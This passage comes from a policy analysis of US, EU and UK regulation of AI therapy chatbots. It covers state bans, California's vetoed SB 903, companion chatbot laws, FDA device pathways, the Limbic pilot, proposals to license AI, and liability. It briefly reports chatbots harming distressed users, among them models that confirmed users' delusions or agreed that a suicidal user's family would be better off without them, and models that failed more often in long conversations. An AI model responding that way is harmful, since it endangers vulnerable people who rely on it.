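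The Assembly passed SB 903 by 74 votes to 1 on 30 August 2026, and the Senate approved the final version by 40 to 0 the next day (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). Padilla's office gave the Assembly vote as 71 to 4, perhaps because members changed or added votes after the first count. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. Both votes were well above the two-thirds majority needed in each house to override a veto, but the legislature very rarely overrides one.

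The legislative record gives the date of the veto but not the governor's reasons. He may have had the same concern as in October 2025, when he vetoed restrictions on children's use of chatbots because they were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban", Newsday reported. SB 903 raised a similar problem, since few if any therapy chatbots could have used its FDA exception right away. But this explanation is a guess, and SB 903 was much narrower than the Illinois act.

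Labour politics may have played a part too. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the governor signed seven of nine AI bills that unions wanted and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. SB 903 fits that description, and a health workers' union co-sponsored it, so it may have been one of the two.

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed limits on the use of AI in patient care, according to Johnson. The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026), a guide for therapists, covers the veto together with his signing of another bill, AB 1979. He also signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognised system for independent audits of AI, and SB 1119, which protects children who use companion chatbots. SB 1119 is the most relevant of these to people who turn to chatbots in distress.

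### An assistant that never claims to be a therapist

If a man in Chicago tells ChatGPT that he is a failure and it takes him through the usual CBT exercise, OpenAI is probably not breaking Illinois law, though this is uncertain. A company that sold an app as "AI therapy" to do the same exercise would be breaking it.

The case against OpenAI is that the conversation is meant to improve the man's mental health and no licensed professional conducts it. Clinicians also helped OpenAI train the model for such conversations, so the company can hardly claim that it didn't expect them. OpenAI could argue that it offers a general-purpose tool, that it has never offered therapy to the public, and that the exemption for self-help resources covers a product that doesn't purport to be therapy. A court would probably hesitate to fine a company for a kind reply to a sad message, particularly since there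 would be no obvious limit on which products the regulator could pursue when even a novelist's writing assistant can end up in the same conversation.

The other laws reach the assistant only in special circumstances:

| Law | Does it cover the conversation? |
|---|---|
| Illinois act | Probably not, though the definition of therapy is broad enough to argue about |
| Nevada's AB 406 | Probably not, because the assistant is not specifically programmed for therapy |
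| California's AB 489 | Only if the assistant implies that it is a licensed professional |
| Utah's HB 452 | Only if the maker claims it can help with a mental health condition, or a reasonable person would think so |
| California's SB 903 (vetoed) | Probably not, unless it purported to offer psychotherapy |

The assistant's legal position changes if it claims to be a psychologist, which some models will do when a user asks them to play one. Nevada forbids companies from programming their systems to make such claims, but it is unclear whether a company "programs" a claim that a user requested. A customised version of ChatGPT published as "Your CBT Therapist" is an easier case because the name itself is a claim, although a regulator would have to decide whether to pursue OpenAI, the person who published it, or both.

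Therapy bans therefore don't affect most current use of conversational AI for mental health. An Illinois resident who loses access to a therapy app can still use ChatGPT. The legal difference between the two depends mostly on what their makers intend and claim, and the therapy app may well have more safeguards.

### Companion chatbot laws

New York and California have also passed laws that apply whether or not anyone mentions therapy. They regulate chatbots that can sustain a personal relationship with the user, and require them to respond to signs of suicide or self-harm.

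New York's law came into force in November 2025. It covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask emotional questions without prompting and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The operator must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The operator must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that does not comply.

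Padilla also wrote SB 243, California's first law of this kind (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *Senator Padilla Introduces Protections from Dangerous AI Therapy Products*). Newsom signed it in October 2025, hours before he vetoed the stricter children's bill. Operators must remind users that they are talking to a chatbot, with a notice every three hours for minors. They must also have a protocol to prevent self-harm content and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they made such referrals. Users injured by a violation can sue the operator.

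In his message vetoing the children's bill, Governor Newsom promised to develop another based on SB 243, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). He signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. It requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf. The bills signed that day also limit chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

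| | New York | California, SB 243 | California, SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | All users | All users, with extra rules for minors | Minors |
| Main duties | Crisis protocol and reminders | Crisis protocol, reminders and annual reports | Independent child safety audits and other protections |
| Who can take a company to court | Attorney general | Injured users | Harmed children or their parents, among others |

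These laws can reach general-purpose assistants that therapy bans miss. California defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, including meeting a user's social needs over repeated conversations. A friendly assistant with memory arguably does that, though its maker could reply that the product is not meant for companionship. New York's definition is a little narrower because the system must also ask emotional questions that go beyond answering the user. Many assistants now ask such questions, as in OpenAI's sample reply to a lonely user.

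The required measures are modest. Most conversations end long before the three-hour reminder, and most users already know they are talking to a machine. The notice may help a child who has lost track of time. It would do little for someone with the delusion that the AI is conscious, since that person already knows it is an AI. Giving a referral is also much less than handing the user over to crisis support. A company can comply by showing a helpline number, even if the chatbot goes on to agree that the user's family would be better off without them.

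Audits could reveal such failures, because an auditor can test what a chatbot writes, but how much they reveal will depend on the tests. An audit that tested only single messages would probably have passed Anthropic's late-2025 models, which failed more often in long conversations. SB 1119 also covers only children, while several of the people in the lawsuits over suicide and delusions were adults.

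### Withdrawals, enforcement and federal attempts at override

The Illinois act changed the market within weeks, before it was tested in court. Slingshot AI, which makes a therapy chatbot called Ash, blocked its app in the state and urged users there to complain to their legislators. The company argued that the law had removed a product designed for mental health while leaving general chatbots available. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but its description is largely accurate. Other companies kept operating while they waited for clearer guidance.

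It is easier for a company to change how it describes its product than to leave a state. Earkick, another maker of a mental health chatbot, stopped using medical language and began calling its product a chatbot for self-care. That may be enough to comply in a state that only bans advertising. It is risky in Illinois, because a new label does not change whether the conversation is a service to improve mental health.

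Advertising bans are also much easier to enforce. An investigator can read a company's website and app store listing in an afternoon, and a screenshot is good evidence of a claim. To prove that a chatbot provided therapy, the investigator has to obtain private conversations and show at a hearing that they were treatment. Regulators with small staffs will probably start with advertising claims.

States often don't need a new law to act against deceptive marketing of chatbots. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general opened an investigation under the state's ordinary consumer protection law into Meta and Character.AI for allegedly marketing chatbots deceptively as mental health tools. The states' suits against OpenAI rest mainly on similar claims.

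Federal politicians have tried several times to limit such state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the proposal from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law to override state AI laws that conflict with national policy, with an exception for child safety. WilmerHale says that AI executives met the president in September 2026 and endorsed an approach favouring industry self-regulation, while Newsom was deciding on California's latest bills.

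An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the therapy bans stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. Whether a federal law would override them depends on its wording. An override of state "AI laws" could remove Nevada's prohibitions, which apply specifically to AI companies. Illinois would have a better argument for keeping its central clause, which forbids any person or company to offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. States have licensed health professionals for well over a century, and Congress might not want to disturb that. SB 1119 would probably survive a federal law with an exception for child safety. New York's rules for companion chatbots would be at greater risk because they also protect adults.

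## What would clinical standards for an AI therapist consist of?

The United States has no finished set of clinical standards for an AI therapist. It has medical device law, which mostly depends on what a maker says its product is for. The FDA has added advice from an expert committee, a discussion paper and a pilot in which a few companies treat patients while they collect evidence. British and EU law also starts from the maker's stated purpose. Some doctors would go further and license AI much as states license people. This approach works well for examinations and limits on practice but badly for discipline and updates.

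### How a chatbot becomes a medical device

Under federal law, AI counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a policy research organisation. To judge that intention, the FDA can consider the product's design, but it relies heavily on the maker's claims in labels and advertisements. Since 2016, the law has excluded from this definition software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating or preventing a disease.

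A company that promises to treat major depression therefore generally needs the FDA's permission to sell its chatbot, while a company that offers the same software for "everyday stress" usually doesn't. In a middle category, called enforcement discretion, a product may meet the legal definition of a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements because the risk is low. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a presentation by an FDA official, gives an example of each category.

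| Example | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| An app that sends daily motivational tips to reduce stress | Not a device |
| An app that gives people diagnosed with anxiety a "Skill of the Day" to use when they feel worse | Enforcement discretion |
| An app that provides behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders alongside supervised outpatient treatment | Regulated device |

A maker of a regulated device has three main routes to market. It can show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale (510(k) clearance), ask the FDA to create a category for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device (De Novo), or go through premarket approval, which requires the most evidence and is meant for the riskiest devices. The FDA already has a category for therapy software without AI. Makers in that category must run well-controlled clinical trials, and their products may supplement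 a patient's usual care but not replace it.

No generative AI product for a mental health condition has completed any of these routes. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a page from the maker of a wellbeing app, found none among the 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI devices in September 2026. Outside mental health, the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc in December 2025 that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). But the model only handles the conversation, and clinical decisions follow a fixed protocol. An AI therapist is harder to limit this way because the conversation is the treatment.

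Slingshot AI, which withdrew its chatbot Ash from Illinois, defends the wellness category. Its psychologist told the FDA's advisory committee that well-designed wellness chatbots can remain low-risk under existing rules. The psychologist added that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them and that they must use it alongside professional care. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, replied that the categories overlap and that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

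Zuckerman's objection is strong because a user's condition can change overnight while the marketing stays the same. But if the FDA regulated products by what users do with them, it would have to treat every general-purpose assistant as a device. The current rule also creates a bad incentive. A company that runs a good trial and wants to advertise the result must go through FDA review, while one with no evidence can start selling immediately if it promises less.

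### The committee's hypothetical patient

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, began by excluding broadly available AI tools, so the committee did not consider how to regulate the assistants that most people use.

FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a case that officials asked committee members to consider. A patient with major depressive disorder is tearful under growing stress and has consistently refused therapy, but is willing to try software. A clinician prescribes a language-model chatbot that imitates a conversation with a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home. The device is for adults 22 and over who are not in therapy.

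Members of the expert panel seemed shocked by the FDA's questions and were at times lost for words, according to *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025). The consumer group Public Citizen objected to the scenario and asked why people with such a serious diagnosis were refusing standard care. That is a good question for the health system, but some patients will keep refusing, and their doctors still have to decide what to offer them.

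The committee thought a prescription chatbot could bring treatment to more people, but it asked for safeguards and trial evidence first. A clinician should check the patient for other causes of the symptoms, such as drug use or a metabolic illness, and agree on a plan in case the patient gets worse. Trials should begin with a clinician overseeing the chatbot, exclude as few people as possible, and compare the chatbot with something better than a waiting list. They should measure daily functioning as well as PHQ-9 scores, and count how often the chatbot misses signs of danger.

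The existing trials fall well short of this. Therabot's used a waiting list, and Limbic's excluded people who said they might harm themselves.

The FDA then asked about versions that patients could buy over the counter and about younger patients, and its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records what the members would want in each case.

| Version of the chatbot | What the committee wanted in addition |
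|---|---|
| Over the counter, for adults already diagnosed with depression | Mild cases only; evidence as strong as for supervised use; a check that the buyer has the diagnosis; long-term safety data |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses; proven ability to rule out other illnesses; extensive randomised trials; a way to stop or escalate when unsure |
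| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating several conditions related to sadness | All of this to a very high standard, plus validated biological or behavioural markers and years of research |
| On prescription, for patients aged 21 and under | Large trials run by specialists in this age group; a design for each stage of development; strict limits on use; continuous oversight by a clinician |

Psychiatry has hardly any validated markers for telling such conditions apart, so the third row amounts to a refusal for now. Members were also very uncomfortable with any over-the-counter or autonomous use by young people.

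The committee's advice does not bind the FDA. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, warned the committee against a prescription-only approach, pointing out that patients often have several conditions at once and that millions already use unregulated models. A prescription does add a barrier, and people can avoid it by using ChatGPT. But at the appointment, a doctor might also discover that an underactive thyroid is making the patient tired and low, which a chatbot can't test for through conversation.

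### A test of competence

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about generative AI in all medical devices. On its web page for the paper, the FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper proposes no policy change and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to adopt its ideas.

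Clinical standards would rate the software's risk on two axes. The first is how independently it acts, from giving neutral information, through directing someone's actions, to acting with no supervision. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Recommending a cream for poison ivy is low on both. Advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to hospital also involves only words, but it is much riskier.

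In a single session, an AI therapist could give neutral information, direct a patient's actions and act alone. It might explain what CBT is, then ten minutes later tell the patient to stop avoiding crowded trains. It might then decide that a patient who has hinted at suicide doesn't need a human, which could be fatal. The FDA would account for this by assessing how conversations realistically develop. A directive reply would not count as less directive because it included "talk to your doctor".

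The FDA's proposal borrows from the way hospitals and licensing boards evaluate clinicians. Regulators cannot test a chatbot on every sentence a user might type, just as examiners do not test a trainee on every patient they might meet. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's proposal to evaluate the finished product "and not the foundation model standing alone". A therapy app could therefore not rely on test results for its underlying model.

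The evaluation would begin with benchmarks, large sets of test cases run without patients. Innolitics lists ten areas for them to cover. The most relevant to therapy are recognising danger, staying within the product's purpose under emotional pressure, admitting uncertainty, and responding consistently to rephrased messages and throughout long conversations. Refusing too often or sending too many people to emergency care would count as a failure.

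Benchmarks cannot show whether patients recover, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. The paper describes five methods, some much better suited to therapy than others.

| Method | How it might work for an AI therapist |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The AI writes replies to messages from past patients |
| Shadow deployment | The AI drafts replies during a human therapist's sessions, but the patient never sees them |
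| Standardised patients | Trained actors hold whole sessions with the AI |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge how the AI handled real cases |
| Prospective study | Patients use the AI and researchers measure what happens to them |

The first two methods work well for software that reads X-rays, because the X-ray stays the same whatever the software concludes. In therapy, what the patient says next depends on the therapist's reply. If the AI would have asked a different question, the rest of the recorded session no longer shows how its own session would have gone. Testing with actors avoids that problem but can't measure recovery, because the actors aren't depressed. The FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study, but for a product that claims to treat major depression, such a study is the only method on the list that measures recovery.

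### Less proof before release, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release if the maker monitors the product closely afterwards. According to a law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the maker might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians read a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

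Innolitics, which advises device makers, strongly supports this exchange. It argues that a trial tests only one version of a product on one group of people, and that the trial's cost can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen disagreed at the committee meeting, arguing that the FDA too often authorises products first and looks for problems later.

Whether clinical standards should rely on trials or monitoring depends on what remains uncertain. Suppose a chatbot causes serious harm to one patient in 1,000. There is a 74% chance that a trial with 300 chatbot users would include no such case (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74), while a service with 20,000 patients would have about 20 on average. Monitoring is therefore much better at finding rare harm, provided somebody recognises it and can distinguish it from harm caused by depression itself.

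Monitoring after release is much worse at showing benefit than at finding rare harms, because it has no comparison group. A regulator could sensibly accept some uncertainty about rare harms before release if it had a plan for finding them and a quick way to stop the product. It would have less reason to accept uncertainty about whether the treatment works, since a moderate-sized randomised trial can resolve it.

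The FDA may not go very far in this direction. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a law firm blog post, notes that the agency has proposed a similar exchange before but has been reluctant to use it, and that the monitoring might require new legal powers. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from Covington, another law firm, warns that formal policy could be years away. It also notes that the FDA's discussion paper does not say which software counts as a device, so the wellness question remains open.

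### What the comments asked for

RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks for clear criteria and worked examples. The Chamber fears that sharp boundaries between risk levels would lead companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. It also prefers tests of specific tasks to claims of general "competency".

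That last request suits therapy. The models that Suhas and colleagues tested handled ordinary CBT exercises but interrupted exposure treatment, so a single score for therapeutic competence would have been misleading. The Chamber is less persuasive when it asks the FDA not to presume that products for patients are riskier than products for professionals, because patients usually can't spot a reply that endorses their own delusion, whereas a psychiatrist can.

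Groups representing hospitals and doctors focused on making developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because developers are best able to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). Device makers have resisted uniform monitoring duties. Their trade association, AdvaMed, told the FDA in response to an earlier request that existing quality rules already provide robust mechanisms, MedTech Dive reported.

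### TEMPO and the telephone therapist

One AI therapist is reaching American patients before clinical standards are settled. Under its TEMPO pilot, the FDA uses enforcement discretion to let selected companies offer devices it has not yet authorised to people in ACCESS, a Medicare payment programme. Medicare is the federal health insurance scheme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that Limbic is the first company in the pilot with an AI-led mental health treatment.

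A voice agent in Limbic's service, Unpacked, conducts 20-minute CBT sessions by scheduled phone call. Patients must have clinically significant depression or anxiety. They can use a landline, which helps older people without reliable internet, and Limbic charges them no copayment. Clinicians review each patient's progress and the content of sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over.

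Limbic does not accept patients with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or eating disorders. The dementia rule matters in Medicare because of its members' age, and the rule on suicidal thoughts must exclude many people with severe depression. If Unpacked does well, that will be little evidence of how AI would treat the patients who most need help.

To join the pilot, Limbic submitted more than 100 pages of documentation, including nine peer-reviewed studies. Selection does not mean the FDA has found Unpacked effective. Limbic will collect data on outcomes, safety and use, which could support a later application for authorisation. It does not appear to have published results from patients in the pilot yet.

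When results come, a comparison of scores before and after treatment will be hard to interpret. If the average PHQ-9 score falls by six points in eight weeks, the AI might account for less than two of those points, because people on Therabot's waiting list improved by 4.2 points over the same period without treatment. If demand exceeds its capacity, Limbic could avoid this problem by choosing at random who starts now and who starts in two months, then comparing the groups. Even this would only show whether Unpacked is better than waiting.

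ACCESS pays companies for patients' outcomes instead of the number of sessions. This removes one bad incentive of consumer apps, which may earn more when people keep chatting. But a company paid when symptom scores fall also earns money from patients who would have recovered anyway, so it has a reason to prefer them.

The arrangement's safety depends heavily on how many patients each clinician supervises. A clinician with 300 patients who each have one session a week would need 100 hours a week to listen to every recording. Reading a two-minute summary of each session would take ten hours, but the clinician would then depend on the software to include what matters. At the advisory committee's meeting, a member asked how to stop companies from meeting a supervision requirement with too few staff. Chase Chick, whose company employs counsellors to oversee its app, said rules should require enough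 licensed professionals for the number of users and hold those professionals accountable.

### Britain and the European Union

British and EU law also classify a device by its intended purpose, but on a scale from Class I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. The maker of an ordinary Class I device declares that the device meets the rules. From Class IIa upwards, an independent body must examine the maker's quality system and technical documentation, including the clinical evidence.

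Limbic was the first company to have a mental health AI product certified as Class IIa in the United Kingdom, according to Fierce Healthcare. That first certificate, from 2023, was for a chatbot that collects information before a patient's first appointment, a much narrower job than therapy. Limbic also offers British patients a chatbot with guided CBT exercises. Class IIa status means outsiders have examined the evidence for the product's stated purpose, but it doesn't require a randomised trial or proof that the product works better than a workbook.

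EU rules are stricter for software. Since 2021, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment has been at least Class IIa, and it moves up to IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Official EU guidance puts cognitive therapy software in Class IIa if a specialist uses its output to choose the therapy, but in Class III, the same class as heart valves, if it assesses a patient's depression and adapts the treatment by itself. Both EU law and the American committee's advice call for much stricter requirements when no clinician is involved.

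The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements. It classes AI in a medical device that needs an outside examination as "high-risk", which brings duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2027. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them by up to a year, and in December to exempt medical devices from most of them because device law has similar requirements. Device law is therefore the more immediate concern for makers of AI therapists.

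A wellness chatbot can avoid both sets of requirements in Europe, much as in the United States. The AI Act still forbids the chatbot's maker from using manipulative techniques that cause significant harm and from exploiting people's vulnerability due to age or disability. The maker must also ensure users know they are dealing with AI. None of these rules requires evidence that the chatbot helps.

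### Licensing an AI like a therapist

Some researchers think device law is the wrong model. According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper cites three proposals based on this view, by Patel and Blumenthal; Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel; and Freyer and colleagues. In the FDA's summary, quoted by Eglovitch, two of the cited works conclude that generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules. They propose that AI instead go through training, licensing examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

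Licensing an AI therapist might begin with an examination on thousands of simulated conversations, followed by closely supervised sessions with a few hundred patients. A regulator could then grant a limited licence, for example to deliver CBT to adults with mild or moderate depression. The developer would have to apply again before the AI could treat teenagers or people with trauma. A board would investigate complaints and could restrict or suspend the licence.

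Patricia Areán, a psychologist who has led research on digital treatments, suggested something similar to the advisory committee. Regulators would evaluate the development team, review transcripts or simulated sessions, and keep measuring quality after release. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily proposed borrowing the six levels of autonomy used for self-driving cars. A licence could then specify how much a system may do alone and which patients it may treat.

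| Part of a human licence | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|
| Examination | Yes, and an AI can take a far longer one, but passing says less about situations outside the test |
| Supervised practice | Partly; supervisors can find faults, but the AI may not learn from their comments |
| Limits on practice | Yes, though conversations can drift across them |
| Continuing competence | Only if the regulator retests the AI after significant updates |
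| Discipline | Only through the company, because a model has no career to protect |
| Liability | Only through a person or company that can pay |

Examinations of people work partly because human abilities go together in fairly predictable ways. A trainee who can discuss a difficult case well will almost certainly notice that a patient is talking about suicide. But Aquilina and colleagues found models that recognised a user's distress and still confirmed the delusion behind it. An examination for AI would therefore have to test many abilities that examiners take for granted in people. It would also need secret questions, because published ones may be in a model's training data.

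California requires marriage and family therapists to complete 3,000 hours of supervised experience, which takes at least two years. An AI model could complete 3,000 hours of sessions in an afternoon by talking to thousands of people at once, but unlike a trainee, it would not learn from the sessions unless its developer retrained it. The purpose of supervising an AI would be to let experts look for faults, so a regulator should specify how many sessions clinicians must read rather than how many hours the AI must practise.

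### One practitioner with half a million patients

If 10,000 human therapists each treat 50 patients, and one therapist in 100 has a dangerous blind spot, such as missing indirect hints of suicide, about 5,000 of the 500,000 patients are exposed to it. If a single AI treats all 500,000, and each version has a 1% chance of the same blind spot, the average number of patients exposed per version is also 5,000. But with the AI, that average reflects a 1% chance that all 500,000 patients are exposed and a 99% chance that none are.

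A board that suspends a human therapist has to find new care for 50 people. If it suspended an AI therapist, half a million people would lose their therapist on the same day, some of them during a bad week, so the board might hesitate even with good evidence of harm. A licence could reduce this problem by requiring the company to keep an earlier approved version ready and to have enough clinicians for the most urgent cases.

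Scale also has an advantage, because a developer can correct a fault in an AI for every patient at once. When a board disciplines one therapist, others may continue to make the same mistake. A correction to an AI could introduce another fault, but developers can limit that danger by giving the new version to 1% of patients first and monitoring the results.

Updates are the hardest problem in adapting human licensing to AI. A therapist changes slowly, so a board can reasonably assume that last year's examination still applies. A new model may be better at most things but worse at discussing suicide, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The FDA already allows predetermined change control plans, in which a maker describes its intended changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. The agency can then approve the plan once instead of approving every update. Guerrieri asked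 how specific such a plan can be for generative AI, and nobody has a very good answer yet.

Most makers of therapy apps also do not control the model they build on. They can ask the developer to keep a particular version available, but developers eventually retire old ones. The FDA has suggested a voluntary, confidential file in which model developers would describe their training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. In its question about the file, the agency refers to developers' "limited incentive to disclose", though Innolitics thinks taking part could set a developer apart from its competitors.

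A full clinical trial for every update is unrealistic. If a trial takes nine months and the model changes every three, the results will apply to a version patients no longer use. The practical alternative is to run a trial on one version and accept later ones if they score at least as well on the benchmarks. This works only if benchmark scores predict patients' recovery, and Limbic's highly rated software did not reduce symptoms more than a workbook. Until researchers establish that link, a regulator would be wise to require a new trial after any major change, such as a new underlying model, and to use benchmarks alone for smaller ones.

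### Who pays when the treatment does harm?

A patient injured by a human therapist's carelessness can sue for malpractice, and the therapist's insurer usually pays. An AI has no money or insurance, so the law has to decide who is liable among the company that built the therapy product, the developer of the model inside it, the clinic that uses the product and the clinician who supervises it.

Jacobson told the advisory committee that developers should bear primary responsibility when a tool directly causes harm, though misuse by others complicates this. Trister said that liability now usually falls on the organisation that deploys the AI, because technology companies have no equivalent of malpractice arrangements. This seems to match responsibility poorly with control. A supervising clinician can fairly be held responsible for ignoring an alert. But if the software never raised one, a clinician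 with 300 patients had little chance of noticing the problem, while the developer could have tested for that failure.

Limbic's arrangement makes responsibility clearer than most. The company set up its own medical group to become a licensed Medicare provider. Because the same business runs the software and employs the clinicians, a patient who is harmed would know whom to sue.

Stricter regulation could make it harder to win such a suit. Abrams warned the committee that companies may use an FDA authorisation as a shield. This worry has some basis in a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that premarket approval, the most demanding route, blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety. Products cleared as equivalent to existing ones generally receive much less protection. Unless Congress provided otherwise, injured patients could therefore find it harder to sue over an AI therapist with premarket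 approval than over one cleared as equivalent to an existing product.

The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. This largely removes the dispute over whether AI is a product or a service, which has occupied the California court in the suits against OpenAI. Under the directive, people can claim for medically recognised psychological harm without proving that the maker was careless, but they must still show that a defect caused the harm.

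A licensing scheme could also require insurance. An insurer that covers 10,000 human therapists can expect a fairly steady number of claims each year because their mistakes are mostly independent. An insurer that covers a single AI with 500,000 patients could face thousands of claims after one bad update. It would probably insist on gradual releases, a tested way to return to the previous version, and a limit on the number of patients, and it would have a financial reason to check that the AI company complied.

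## Would a ban protect people better than clinical standards?

A ban and strict clinical standards would both rule out most of today's therapy chatbots, because few could pass a serious test of whether they work. Which policy protects people better depends largely on what users do after losing a chatbot, which nobody has measured.

### Why some want a ban

Doctors normally give patients a new drug only after it has been tested, and many supporters of bans want the same rule for AI. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the FDA's advisory committee that there was no high-quality evidence that current generative models are effective in mental health care, and that high-risk ones should be restricted for now (Craven, 2025, *Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices*).

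Under clinical standards, an unproven product also has to wait, but its maker knows what result would end the wait. The Illinois act would bar an unsupervised chatbot even if it had outperformed human therapists in ten trials. Missing evidence is therefore a good argument for a temporary ban but not for a permanent one.

Another argument is that an AI, unlike a therapist, has no licence that a board can take away. California's state associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists made this argument to legislators, according to the Senate privacy committee's analysis, writing that AI tools cannot bear legal and ethical accountability as clinicians do, including the duty of care. Bertina and Shakeri, who work at an AI company, make a similar point in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026). In their account, users feel that a counsellor is advising them, but designers, service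 providers, regulators and users share responsibility so loosely that nobody is clearly accountable for the advice.

No board can strike off a chatbot, but the same is true of a drug, and the law responds by making the manufacturer liable and letting a regulator withdraw the product. Legislators can also give a company some of a clinician's duties. California's AB 1979 brings health care chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The duty to act at once when a patient is in danger is harder to transfer, and the comparison with drugs doesn't help, because users may tell a chatbot that they want to die. Standards can cover that duty only if they require a human who can respond at any hour.

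Many therapists also believe that therapy depends on a human relationship. Joy Alafia, who heads the family therapists' association, said that clients put their trust in "the human on the other side of that conversation", according to the Office of Senator Padilla. If therapy works through empathy and lived experience, a chatbot imitates it without providing what makes it effective.

The evidence for this is mixed. Bertina and Shakeri cite a study in which people rated ChatGPT's answers to 50 personal dilemmas as more empathetic and more helpful than those of newspaper advice columnists, but still preferred to take their own problems to a human. The Senate's floor analysis cites an experiment in which people who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid to disclose personal matters. Neither study shows that anyone recovered. The most useful evidence would be a trial that compares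 a chatbot with a human therapist over a full course of treatment. Even if the therapist did much better, many users would still not have one available to choose.

More troubling, cheap AI could become the only therapy poor patients get. An insurer that can buy AI sessions for a few dollars has less reason to pay therapists, and a clinic that has lost its therapists may struggle to rehire them. Bertina and Shakeri, who treat access to counselling as a question of justice, cite a review's warning that language models could make mental health care more unequal.

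Good trial results for AI would not remove this worry, since a chatbot could work fairly well and still displace better care. But a ban would probably not make care more equal, because people who can afford a therapist could replace a banned app with one, while others will tend to use a free assistant. Legislators could instead regulate insurers, for example by letting them cover AI therapy only if patients can switch to a human therapist within two weeks. That rule would be hard to enforce in places where no therapist has openings.

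Companies may gain control over the standards meant to restrain them. Michael Abrams's complaint that the FDA authorises products too readily points to this risk. Companies may also release new models faster than regulators can test the old ones. A ban seems more durable because it doesn't need a new benchmark for each model.

Yet lobbyists can weaken a ban too. The April version of California's SB 903 let AI talk with patients if it was consistent with FDA guidance for low-risk wellness products, which could have covered many apps. By June the exception was narrower and required FDA approval, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, but the next legislature could widen it again. A ban can also miss new models if it depends on what companies claim their products are.

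### Why others want standards

The most common argument for allowing AI therapy is that many people cannot find a therapist. The FDA cited insufficient access to providers when it opened its advisory meeting, and said that AI devices might help close the gap (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* transcript, 2025). TechNet, a technology trade association, warned that SB 903 would make clinicians a bottleneck during a shortage (So, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*, 2026).

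A shortage of therapists makes effective treatment more valuable, but it isn't evidence that a particular chatbot works. It also makes a bad chatbot more dangerous, because a user without a therapist may have nobody to notice that the conversations are becoming harmful. The shortage is therefore a much better reason to test these products quickly than to skip the tests.

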